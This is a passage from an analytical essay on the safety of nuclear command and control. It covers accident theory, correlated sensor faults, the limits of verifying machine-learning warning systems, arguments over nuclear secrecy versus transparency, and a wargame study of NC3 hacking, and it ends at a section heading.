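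Aircraft carriers are good evidence that a system can be safe even if nobody understands all of it. Rochlin and his co-authors believed that probably no one in the navy knew every task on a carrier and how it fitted with the rest. The crews managed because people knew their neighbours' jobs, and because even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. A sailor who stopped them by mistake was not punished.

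But carrier crews learn by doing the actual work, sometimes making up to a thousand of these settings in a day. When one ship lost just two weeks of preparation to budget cuts, the researchers could see that the risks had increased. Nuclear crews also train constantly, but they cannot learn from how well they judged a real nuclear missile attack on the United States, because there has never been one.

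Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, question whether aircraft carriers contradict Perrow. If something looks wrong in peacetime, the crew can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere, which makes the system loosely coupled. Landing the aircraft safely is also the main purpose of the exercise, so safety seldom competes with other goals, as it would in a war. An officer assessing a missile warning can't delay the missiles, and is under strong pressure to act quickly because the force has to be able to launch before it is destroyed.

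These engineers also think Perrow is too pessimistic. They accept the argument about backups, and cite a reactor in Michigan that partly melted in 1966 after a piece of metal, added for safety, broke loose and blocked the coolant. But they point out that backups are among the least effective ways to make something safe. Designers can often remove a hazard, simplify the system or add slack instead. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A shipbuilder can fit lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

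Sagan suggests something similar for nuclear weapons. He would like Russia and the United States to become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with very small arsenals, warheads stored away from the missiles, and civilian organisations in charge of the warheads. A false alarm could not then lead to a launch within minutes. But an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could assemble them, which is the always/never dilemma again.

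Researchers still disagree about when backups do harm. Sagan has suggested that adding guards to a nuclear site might make it less secure, because one fault could affect them all, each guard might leave the work to others, or managers might feel safe enough to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force on a computer, and the results supported two of these three ideas. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that such arguments show only that managers should think carefully about numbers, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. Similarly, a second warning sensor can be well worth having, but its value seems to depend on what it shares with the first.

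### Too many combinations to test

Testing each part of a system separately will not reveal how the parts behave together. Suppose there were 100 NC3 systems, fewer than Shanahan counts in the US Air Force alone. Testers would have (100 × 99) / 2 = 4,950 pairs to check and (100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2) = 161,700 groups of three. A team that tested one group of three every hour, day and night, would need more than 18 years. The accident at Three Mile Island resulted from four failures, and 100 systems contain 3,921,225 groups of four.

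These are counts of possible interactions, and most are probably harmless, or impossible because the systems have no connection. Good designers keep it that way. But each system can be in many states, and two systems may interact only when one is overloaded or halfway through a software update. Testers should concentrate on the combinations that look dangerous, but this relies on someone having thought of them, and nobody thought of the bomber over Thule.

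Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls NC3 one of the least understood parts of American defences and notes that many components are only now moving from analogue to digital technology. Digital equipment can be faster and more resilient, but it can also fail in ways the old equipment could not. Responsibility for the work is still split among several organisations, even though the head of STRATCOM nominally leads the whole enterprise.

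### Two alarms with one hidden cause

The American safeguard against false warnings relies on two independent kinds of sensor. An example with invented numbers shows how much the safeguard depends on that independence.

Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Each of two sensors detects 99 percent of attacks, and each gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks. One sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm from that sensor alone would mean only about a 1 percent chance of an attack.

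A second sensor would make warnings much more reliable if its errors were independent of the first one's. Both sensors would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. They would both give a false alarm on the same day only about once in the whole period, because 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 is one in 100 million. If both sensors gave an alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 99 percent.

But suppose the sensors send their data through the same computer, and a fault in it triggers both alarms on one day in 100,000. This adds about 1,000 false double alarms, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to 98 in 1,099, or about 9 percent.

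| What the operator sees | Real attacks in 100 million days | False alarms in 100 million days | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from one sensor, before the other reports | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| Alarms from two sensors with a shared fault | 98 | 1,001 | About 9% |

An operator who doesn't know about the fault sees two alarms and concludes that an attack is almost certain, when the warning is probably false. The operator has reasoned correctly from what the manual says about the sensors. If a president launches on the operator's advice, a false belief about the country's own system will have caused the miscalculation.

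Operators are unlikely to discover the fault from experience in time. It would appear about once in 274 years, so the system would have roughly a 90 percent chance of running for 30 years without showing it. Each sensor's records would also look normal, because the shared fault would cause only a tenth of that sensor's false alarms. For a double alarm to mean a 90 percent chance of attack, the shared fault would have to be as rare as one day in 10 million. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is this rare would take about 80,000 years without a shared false alarm, so engineers would have to find the fault by studying the design.

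The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarms. If the chance that day were one in 1,000, perhaps because of a severe crisis, two alarms would mean about a 99 percent chance of attack even with the shared fault. The fault matters most when an attack is unlikely, so leaders in calm times have good reason to doubt any warning. But if a crisis leads them to overestimate the chance of an attack, they will trust a false alarm too much.

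Sensors that rely on different physical principles avoid some shared faults. A cloud that reflects sunlight into a satellite will not fool a radar. But this variety doesn't protect equipment further along the chain, where data from both sensors may pass through the same software, or a training tape may end up on a live display, as happened at NORAD. Lindsay suggests using different kinds of equipment so that one weakness does not affect everything, but warns that this makes the parts much harder to integrate. The extra integration work can produce the unplanned interactions that Perrow worried about.

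### What machine learning adds

Programmers write ordinary software as a series of instructions, and another programmer can check whether each one is right, although this may take a long time in a large program. To build a neural network, a common type of machine-learning system, engineers supply many examples, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers fit the examples. Nobody specifies how the network should reach an answer. It may contain millions of these numbers, and looking at them one by one explains very little.

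There are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a neural network for nuclear warning on test flights, space launches and simulations. The network might learn to recognise some quirk of the simulations. It would still do well in tests on more simulated attacks, so engineers might not find the problem until a real event looked different. Two networks trained on the same simulations could share the same mistake, and they would then appear to be independent checks when they were not.

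Formal verification could in principle help, because it proves mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input, including untested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that this can work for small neural networks but is hard in general. Each unit in the networks studied can be on or off. If we know which units are on, the network reduces to simple arithmetic that a computer can easily check. But a network with 300 units has up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

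Their program avoided checking them all by ruling out huge groups at once. It proved several safety properties of 300-unit networks for an experimental system that helps drones avoid collisions. But they also proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

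The NP-completeness result is about computational complexity, which measures how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The complexity of a command system, in Perrow's sense, is about how its parts interact and how well people understand those interactions. The two need not go together, since verifying a small network can be a hard computation while a telephone exchange with thousands of parts may be easy to check. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that any particular warning network is impossible to verify.

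Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. The best, such as alpha-beta-CROWN, can now prove limited properties of some networks with millions of parameters, such as that slightly changing the brightness of an image will never change the network's answer. Large language models are thousands of times bigger than these networks.

Even a perfect verifier would need a precise requirement to check. For a warning system, the important requirement is to report an attack only when there is one. To write this in a form a computer could check, engineers would need an exact description of how every attack and every harmless event might appear to the sensors. With that description, they could write the detection rules themselves and would have little need for machine learning.

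Shanahan worries that when several such models feed information to one another, a small error in one could grow as it passes through the others. People under pressure may not question the result because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. As of September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. But he thought AI would almost certainly enter the intelligence and conventional systems around them. He wants American leaders to require analysts to disclose any generative AI they used in assessments supporting nuclear options.

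### Secrecy makes complexity harder to correct

Outsiders sometimes notice dangers that an organisation's own members have missed or would rather not discuss. Secrecy keeps most of them away, and it can also help members hide problems from their superiors.

During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously breached safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without outside authorisation. Sagan found that during an investigation after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. The leadership therefore believed in a safeguard that its own officers had removed. The military did not change the relevant procedures after this or the other incidents Sagan describes from the crisis, and he says commanders repeated many of the accident-prone operations during the nuclear alert of October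 1973.

The Soviet navy similarly missed a weakness in its own communications. In the early 1970s it sent many unencrypted messages to a missile submarine base through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, which it considered safe from American spies. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable, and the United States used what it learned to follow Soviet missile submarines on patrol. Soviet commanders assumed that their forces were secure unless someone proved otherwise, and they learned of the tap only when an American spying for the Soviet Union told them. An independent inspector with permission to look for weaknesses might well have questioned the lack of encryption sooner.

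SAC once had such inspectors, though it did not welcome them. In the 1950s, civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, studied the vulnerability of American bomber bases. SAC officers feared that the study would lead to interference and embarrass the Air Force before Congress. The analysts had to bypass them and brief senior Air Force leaders, and the Air Force then radically changed where it based its bombers and how it refuelled them. The analysts worked with classified information, so this case supports independent scrutiny more than public disclosure.

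Sagan thinks the problem is worse in countries that develop nuclear weapons secretly. Officials divide the work so that few people know more than their own part, which leaves few who can check the safety of the whole. Without public debate, the military and the weapons laboratories can also more easily put their own interests first.

Machine learning could make scrutiny harder still. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks describes national security agencies as one black box, because secrecy hides their work from outsiders, and AI systems as another, because even their users may not understand how they reach their results. When an agency uses such a system in secret, Congress, the courts and the public struggle to check whether its use is lawful and the system works properly. Giving a congressional committee access to the classified files would solve only part of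 the problem, because the officials who answer its questions may not understand the system either.

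## The case that transparency weakens deterrence

Defenders of secrecy can accept that it hampers inspectors, legislators and even a state's own commanders, and still think its benefits outweigh these harms. If openness helps a rival destroy a state's nuclear weapons or the links that control them, the rival has a reason to attack and the state has a reason to launch early.

The strength of this argument depends on what a state would disclose, such as where its forces are, how many it has, how well they would survive an attack, or what a secret weapon can do.

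### Why silos protect less than they did

A state can protect its nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers), by moving and hiding them, or by having so many that some will survive. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is undermining the first two methods. Arms reductions since the Cold War have weakened the third.

A shorter 2018 version, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, compares two hypothetical American attacks on 200 hardened missile silos, with two warheads aimed at each silo.

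| | 1985 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one warhead from a land-based missile destroys a silo | 54% | About 75% |
| Chance that one warhead from a submarine destroys a silo | Under 10% | About 80% |
| Silos left after the attack | 42 | Possibly none |

The 1985 result is easy to reproduce. A silo has a 46 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 21 percent chance of surviving two (0.46 × 0.46), which leaves about 42 of 200 silos. The same calculation for 2018 leaves about 12 silos if the warheads come from land and 8 if they come from submarines, so the 2018 result of zero seems to depend on other improvements that Lieber and Press describe.

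One of these is rapid retargeting. Modern warheads rarely miss, so most of the remaining failures are malfunctions, and American crews can reassign a failed missile's target to another missile within minutes. Attackers can also aim more than two warheads at a silo. This used to achieve little because of the timing. Warheads had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or one explosion might destroy the next warhead, and six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud formed that could destroy later arrivals. If the first two warheads missed, the dust protected the silo from the third. The dust matters much less now that almost every warhead that arrives hits its target.

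Lieber and Press stress that these results come from a targeting model, which leaves out the attackers' skill and the chance that the victim launches on warning. The inputs are also uncertain. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the 2017 article, gives a submarine warhead about a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo.

States can't hide silos because satellites can see them. The model matters to the argument about secrecy because a state that can't rely on concrete to protect its missiles has to rely more on concealment.

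### Finding missiles that move

Lieber and Press think concealment is getting harder too. The first American spy satellites could detect objects about 25 feet across, and analysts sometimes waited weeks for the film. Commercial satellites can now show objects a foot across, and the pictures arrive almost at once. Drones can stay near a target, and hidden sensors can monitor a road junction for months or years.

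To test what this might mean in a war, Lieber and Press used mapping software to estimate how well the United States could watch North Korea's roads. They found that existing satellites could photograph the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that drones could watch the whole network continuously. They acknowledge in a footnote that the result doesn't carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China (Ludvik 2017, *Article Review 88*).

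Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that an attacker who found mobile missiles would still have to track all the launchers at once, across a country trying to hide them, and pass their positions to its own forces. Even then, the launchers could move while the attacking weapons were on their way.

In *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, an exchange of letters, Green, Long and colleagues (2017) debate whether the United States could destroy enough of China's nuclear forces to limit the damage from a war. Green and Long think it might. Glaser and Fetter disagree, and imagine a launcher that can drive at 65 kilometres an hour in any direction across the flat rock of the Gobi Desert. In the roughly 30 minutes a missile takes to arrive, the launcher could move anywhere within an area of about 3,300 square kilometres. The entire American ballistic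 missile force, with 1,490 warheads, could cover between 25,000 and 60,000 square kilometres, so it would destroy only 8 to 20 launchers, even if the attackers knew exactly where each one was when they fired.

The area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of the time it has to move. If the last sighting were an hour old when the attackers fired, the launcher would have an hour and a half to move instead of half an hour, and the area would be nine times as large. The whole American force could then cover the areas around only one or two launchers. An attacker would therefore gain a great deal from knowing a launcher's current position, but almost nothing from knowing where it was last month unless it keeps returning to the same places.

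Green and Long suspect that an enemy could find China's mobile missile launchers. Crews need fuel, rest and contact with their support vehicles, and they may have to fire from sites surveyed in advance. Radio messages can reveal their location, and an enemy could tap commercial telephone lines. China could jam radar satellites, but the jamming would give the enemy an idea of where to look. Glaser and Fetter reply that jammers are cheap enough for China to deploy hundreds for every missile. China could also cover its real missiles with materials that make them look like decoys, which may be easier than building convincing decoys.

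Nobody can settle this with public information, because governments classify the performance of the best sensors. Green and Long think it is hard to say which country would win such a contest over many years. Lieber and Press, like Glaser and Fetter, think a rich country can keep its forces safe if it accepts the cost. On their view, the case for hiding locations is strongest for poorer states with few weapons and powerful enemies.

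### Submarines

The physicist Saperstein objected that nothing described in Lieber and Press's article threatened missile submarines deep in the ocean. Carr and MacDonald added that Lieber and Press had listed the improvements that help those searching without comparing them with the ones that help those hiding.

Snyder and Pelopidas made the objection more precise in *New Era or New Error?* (2019). They argued that Lieber and Press had extrapolated from American success in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War without considering the physical limits of sensors. In their view, Lieber and Press should have started by estimating the greatest distance at which an American missile submarine could be detected by its sound, but had not done so. Snyder and Pelopidas cited a 1980s estimate that an Ohio-class submarine gives off 90 to 110 decibels. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions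 loses 60 decibels over the first kilometre, so a quiet submarine's sound soon fades into the noise of the sea, although large arrays of underwater microphones can recover some of it.

Lieber and Press had already replied to Saperstein that submarines were not always safe. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. New American submarines will also have to evade whatever sensors Russia and China build over the next 30 to 40 years. The warning is fair, especially for Russia and China, whose submarines face the most capable anti-submarine forces, but the reply doesn't include the missing distance. Ludvik concludes that the evidence shows how vulnerable submarines once were and could become, but not how vulnerable they are now.

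Horowitz is also sceptical that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent. The drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, but they have little room for batteries and cannot easily send messages through water. Horowitz thinks that even tracking British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would require a very large number of sensors and better batteries.

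### Command posts and links

An attacker may find it easier to disable the command system than to destroy the weapons. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, counts about 500 targets for an attack on American missiles, bombers and submarine bases, but thinks the country's NC3 probably has only a few dozen critical points. The attacker might not have to disable them permanently, because delaying a warning or an order by a few minutes could give other weapons time to reach the missiles.

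Most nuclear states have simpler command systems and less money to protect them. They can put command posts in vehicles or aircraft, but Green and Long point out that the sensors that track mobile missiles can also track these command posts. The more an enemy knows about where the leaders will be and which links carry their orders, the more tempting decapitation becomes, meaning an attack to kill the leaders or cut them off from their forces.

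A government that fears decapitation may take steps that make an accident or an unauthorised launch more likely. Press's examples include raising the alert level, dispersing the weapons and giving lower commanders the authority to fire. Glaser and Fetter suggest that China could respond to American improvements by launching on warning or by delegating launch authority in advance. They accept that both would increase the risk of accidental and unauthorised use, but think Chinese leaders could reasonably decide to take that risk. Green and Long doubt that China would go so far, because authoritarian leaders worry about losing control of the weapons to their own officers. Soviet launch procedures, for example, required approval from at least three members of the high command.

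This may be the best argument for secrecy, because it starts from the same fear of losing control that leads others to ask for openness. Horowitz makes the related point that states confident in their second strike have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces, and expects weaker nuclear powers such as North Korea to find automation more tempting.

Press thinks some states would feel threatened by even minor damage to their command systems. Russia, Pakistan and North Korea rely on nuclear weapons partly to stop a stronger enemy from winning a conventional war. To use a few weapons and then negotiate, their leaders would need to follow the battle, know which weapons were left, send detailed orders and still be able to talk to the enemy afterwards. That takes a much better command system than firing everything in revenge.

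But hiding command posts makes the problem of entanglement worse, because American conventional attacks, as Press notes, usually begin with radars, communications and leadership.

### Keeping rivals guessing about numbers

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. For decades it had far fewer weapons than the United States, and many of its missiles would probably not have survived a surprise attack. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argued in a 2013 article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, that China deterred an attack because the United States could not be sure of destroying all of China's weapons.

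Suppose an attacker has found 20 of a country's launchers and can destroy them all. If it knows the country has only 20, it can expect to escape retaliation. But if it thinks there is an even chance that another five are hidden, it must expect a 50 percent chance of nuclear retaliation even after a perfect attack on the first 20. Publishing an accurate total would remove this doubt, which protects the country even if the hidden launchers don't exist.

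The same doubt can alarm a rival. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist who taught at Georgetown University, led a study of China's military tunnels which suggested they might hide as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most specialists rejected that figure and thought China had a few hundred, but China's silence made the higher estimate harder to disprove. In his Progressive Hub article *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security*, the analyst Matt Korda argues that such ambiguity leads rivals to assume the worst and build more weapons. He also cites Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, who thinks openness about nuclear weapons can help the United States deter its enemies.

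Secrecy about numbers is most useful to a country with very few weapons. When the total is large, an attacker already knows that some weapons would probably survive, and the exact figure makes little difference to its decision. A large total is also harder to keep secret. In 2021 independent researchers found fields of new Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite pictures. Green and Long note that even tunnels may help an attacker, because weapons behind a known entrance are easy to trap.

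Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. It usually says that it will not be the first country to introduce them to the Middle East. Its neighbours believe the weapons exist, so defenders of the policy think Israel gets most of the deterrence it wants. They also think an open declaration would pressure Arab governments and Iran to build their own weapons, and would create difficulties for the United States, which opposes the spread of nuclear weapons but supports Israel.

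Critics question how much Israel's unacknowledged nuclear weapons deter attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, although their leaders had good reason to suspect that Israel had such weapons. Defenders can answer that the two countries mainly tried to recover land they had lost in 1967 rather than destroy Israel, but Egypt and Syria might have limited their aims for other reasons, such as Israel's conventional strength. The historian Avner Cohen objects in *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010) that the policy also prevents democratic debate and oversight. A government that won't admit to having the weapons can hardly explain who may order their use or how it prevents accidents. As a side effect, the policy therefore hides Israel's launch procedures and safeguards, though its supporters mostly defend it for other reasons.

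### Doubt about whether an attack would work

An attacker that knows exactly what the other side has may still not know whether its own weapons, sensors and plans will work. Suppose it has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers. Its chance of destroying all 20 is only about 36 percent (0.95^20).

If the damage from retaliation would be 100 times the benefit of a successful attack, attacking makes sense only when the chance of success is above 99 percent. A little doubt, created by a few decoys or uncertainty about where an order might come from, can therefore be enough to prevent an attack. Horowitz thinks that so many things could go wrong with an attack on mobile missiles that "an attacker is likely to think twice".

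Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in the 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could help a state deceive its enemies as well as find their hidden missiles and submarines, and that more confusion might strengthen deterrence. Many writers fear that AI will find these weapons and make a successful first strike possible.

A defender could use AI to plan decoy movements that resemble those of real launchers, or to produce misleading radio traffic. An AI system trained on past observations to recognise launchers may fail when the defender deliberately changes what the sensors detect. The defender also has the easier task, because the attacker has to find nearly all the launchers, and keeping a few hidden may be enough to deter an attack.

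But an attacker's restraint depends on what it believes. A government that trusts its new surveillance system too much will not feel the doubt that ought to hold it back. Horowitz expects such overconfidence to be most common when a technology is new, and warns that leaders might take more risks in a crisis because they think AI has given them a surveillance advantage.

Geist's argument is much more convincing for hiding weapons than for interfering with a rival's warning system. Decoys that hide a launcher leave an attacker unsure that it can win. But false signals in a rival's warning system could leave it unsure whether it is under attack, and waiting may then look more dangerous than firing.

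Green and Long also object that a state may benefit from its ability to disarm a rival even without much confidence in that ability. If both sides know that the stronger one has some chance of limiting the damage, the weaker one may give way in a crisis because it expects the stronger one to take more risks. Glaser and Fetter agree that this advantage could matter in bargaining, but think uncertainty about whether the attack would work reduces it. Doubt may therefore prevent a deliberate first strike but not the threats and confrontations that could lead to one.

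The historical record is consistent with the idea that doubt restrains attackers. According to Ludvik, stronger states have considered destroying the arsenals of small nuclear powers, but no crisis has ended in such an attack. Ludvik mostly credits other causes, including the smaller country's conventional forces, its alliances and international norms, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much doubt contributed. Researchers have begun to test the effect more directly with wargames and survey experiments.

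### When a secret stops working

Like hacking tools, some other military capabilities stop working once the enemy learns about them. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability (Green and Long, 2017, *Invisible Doomsday Machines*).

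But a secret capability cannot deter anyone who doesn't know it exists. Green and Long illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but has not yet told the Americans. They also point out that the machine, unusually, would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, so the Soviets gained nothing by hiding it.

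Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, propose that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it with something else that does the same job and when the rival's ability to counter it is in doubt.

CANOPY WING, the reported American programme to disrupt Soviet command, was a clear case for secrecy because it seemed hard to replace and the Soviets could probably have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. They may have done so in the mid-1980s, at least for their long-range nuclear forces. The case for secrecy was weaker in 1983, when the United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and the Soviet government lied about it. The Americans had other ways to collect such information, and the Soviet air defence force was unlikely to replace its procedures and codes quickly.

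A state may also be able to reveal what a weapon does without explaining how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, while reportedly feeding them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had found a way to detect the aircraft. Holmes (2020) recommends this approach more generally in *Article Review 145*. For example, a navy could show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding the missile's technical details.

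Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, raise the possibility that disclosing a weapon could also encourage a rival to copy it. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests that provoking a response may be useful, because a rival that only partly understands a new weapon may waste money defending against it.

Extreme secrecy makes a weapon harder for its owner to use. Green and Long report that many players in classified American wargames are not allowed to know about the most secret programmes. The organisers tell them only that some capability exists and will work. One wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

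### Weaknesses and promises

Telling a rival that its weakness has been discovered can make it desperate. Von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, recalls that the Kennedy administration told the Soviets during the 1961 Berlin crisis that new satellites had shown how few long-range missiles they had. Von Hippel, drawing on a book by the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, argues that this drove Khrushchev to send shorter-range missiles secretly to Cuba the following year.

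Historians also give other reasons for the decision, including Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba from an American invasion. But the case is useful because the information was accurate and its disclosure probably corrected a false belief about the balance of forces, yet this did not make the next two years safer. The Soviets already knew how few missiles they had, but after the disclosure they could no longer benefit from American uncertainty.

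Von Hippel makes a similar complaint about Lieber and Press. By publicising the idea that the United States could destroy Russian or Chinese forces in a surprise attack, they may strengthen worst-case thinking in those countries and make a false alarm more believable. Their work uses only unclassified information, so classification alone would not solve this problem.

A government can also trap itself by disclosing exactly when it would use nuclear weapons. A rival may feel free to do anything short of the stated limit. If the rival crosses the limit, the government has to carry out the threat or damage its reputation. Vagueness leaves more room to back down. In a 2000 article, *The Commitment Trap*, Sagan argued that even deliberately vague threats can create pressure to act. If a president hints at a nuclear response to a chemical attack and the attack happens anyway, the president may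 feel obliged to follow through.

### How much secrecy the arguments justify

In a 2012 piece republished by the Carnegie Endowment, Acton criticised the common view that transparency is an "unalloyed good". Acton wrote that many advocates of disarmament don't ask whether openness could weaken deterrence, because they don't want to seem to endorse deterrence. As long as nuclear weapons exist, Acton thinks everyone has an interest in avoiding disclosures that cause an arms build-up or make nuclear use more likely.

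In *Truth or Dare*, Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023) found that states choose between transparency and ambiguity according to the situation, mainly to support deterrence or meet arms control commitments. They still think transparency makes relations between nuclear states more stable and predictable. They suggest that Britain, France and China start by publishing total numbers of deployed warheads and launchers, and add details about bases, submarines and missiles later. They expect China to refuse, at least at first.

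This order makes sense if totals help an attacker less than locations do, though China's leaders might reasonably have disagreed when their arsenal was small. The proposal also relied on the United States and Russia continuing to share information under New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a month after the paper appeared, and the treaty expired three years later. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control addresses the underlying problem that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack.

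The arguments about survival give good reasons to hide the current positions of mobile missiles and submarines, the weak points in NC3 and the whereabouts of people who could order retaliation. They give much less reason to hide safeguards such as the two-person rule, which still works when it is public knowledge.

A state that announces that its weapons are useless without a code only the president can send may reassure people who worry about unauthorised use, but it also reveals to an enemy that killing the president could prevent retaliation. A state with a fragile command system therefore has some reason to keep quiet about its strictest locks or, if it discloses them, to explain that others can also send the code.

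A state may want rivals to know that a launch procedure such as predelegation exists, but not how it works. It may also benefit from leaving the exact conditions for nuclear use vague. Britain publicly acknowledges that each prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of its missile submarines, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An enemy therefore knows that killing the prime minister might not prevent retaliation, but because the letters' contents are secret, it cannot tell what the commanders would do.

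## Does uncertainty push leaders to strike first or to hold back?

In 1987 Ashton Carter, who later became US defence secretary, warned that the superpowers could become so afraid for their command systems that they would seriously consider striking first. Many writers on hacking expect the same reaction today. Defenders of secrecy instead expect leaders to wait when they are unsure what will happen. In 2011 the political scientists Jennifer Mitzen and Randall Schweller argued that leaders are most dangerous when they feel certain and are wrong.

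No nuclear state is known to have disabled another's command system during a crisis, so there is no historical case against which to test the three predictions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested them with a wargame instead.

### A crisis with four sets of secrets

Between 2018 and 2020, 580 people played the game in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, MIT and the nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State" and chose its own head of state and ministers. About 71 percent of the players were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and roughly one in six was a nuclear expert.

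Our State and its neighbour, Other State, are equally strong nuclear powers. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region, declares the region its own and hints that it might use nuclear weapons to keep it. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario and chose their actions from a list of sixteen. The players then filled in surveys individually.

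The researchers randomly gave each team one of four combinations of secrets. Some teams had an exploit, a way to hack into Other State's NC3. They read in their handout that it would probably work, would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, and would be fairly hard to trace. Other teams had a vulnerability, meaning Other State had the same kind of access to their NC3 and nobody knew how to fix it. The remaining teams had both or neither.

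| | Exploit only | Both | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Nuclear use, first scenario | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear use, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half that rate | None given | None given |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | None given | None given |

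In the second scenario, 81 percent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The rate was almost 90 percent among teams with an exploit and lowest among those with only a vulnerability.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives these percentages without any tests of statistical significance, and the groups were small. Only 97 teams played the second scenario, with 23 to 26 in each group. The percentages imply that five teams with only the exploit used nuclear weapons, as did three teams with both. (The paper's overall rate of 9 percent implies nine teams, one more than this.)

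By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a split as uneven as eight launches among 50 teams and none among 47 would happen only about six times in 1,000 if exploits made no difference. The link between exploits and nuclear use is therefore probably real within the game. By the same test, however, a gap as large as the one between 21 and 11 percent would appear by chance nearly half the time. Exploits also seemed to raise the alert rate in the first scenario, but a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in five.

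### Why the vulnerable teams held back

Neither the teams with only a vulnerability nor the teams with no secrets used nuclear weapons, so comparing their launches can't establish that the vulnerability caused restraint. The evidence for that comes mainly from the surveys. In the vulnerability-only group, 60 percent of players said after the first scenario that the weakness had discouraged nuclear use, and 48 percent said so after the second.

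The Hoover Institution's *Group 1 Questions (NC3 Access/Vulnerabilities)*, a questionnaire from the game, lists "Created incentive not to use nuclear force" among the answers players could tick. People explaining a decision afterwards may choose the reason that sounds most responsible. Some of the written answers also suggest that players held back because they thought their weapons might not work, rather than out of caution. One player said the team "didn't think we'd be able to" use its weapons, and another doubted that its deterrent was real. A hostile hacker would want to create such doubts.

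The absence of launches also does not rule out a serious risk of a first strike. If one in 20 governments in this position would strike first, there would still be about a 31 percent chance that none of 23 teams would launch (0.95<sup>23</sup>), and a one-in-20 risk would be alarming in a real crisis. The game is good evidence that vulnerable players do not usually rush to launch, but it cannot show that leaders almost never would.

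More worryingly, vulnerability also led many teams to try to protect their ability to retaliate by giving lower commanders authority to launch or by automating the decision. In the milder first scenario, one team with both secrets told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State used nuclear weapons or successfully attacked the team's NC3, and it planned to tell Other State about the order. A team with only a vulnerability wanted to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate after a nuclear attack or if the country lost the war.

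Neither predelegation nor automation was on the list of sixteen actions, so the teams thought of these steps themselves. The paper doesn't report how many teams in each group took them, so it is unclear how much more common they were among vulnerable teams. The first team's orders made its forces harder to disable but also harder to control, because a commander who mistook a technical fault for a successful cyberattack could start a nuclear war without disobeying anyone.

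### What teams did with a secret advantage

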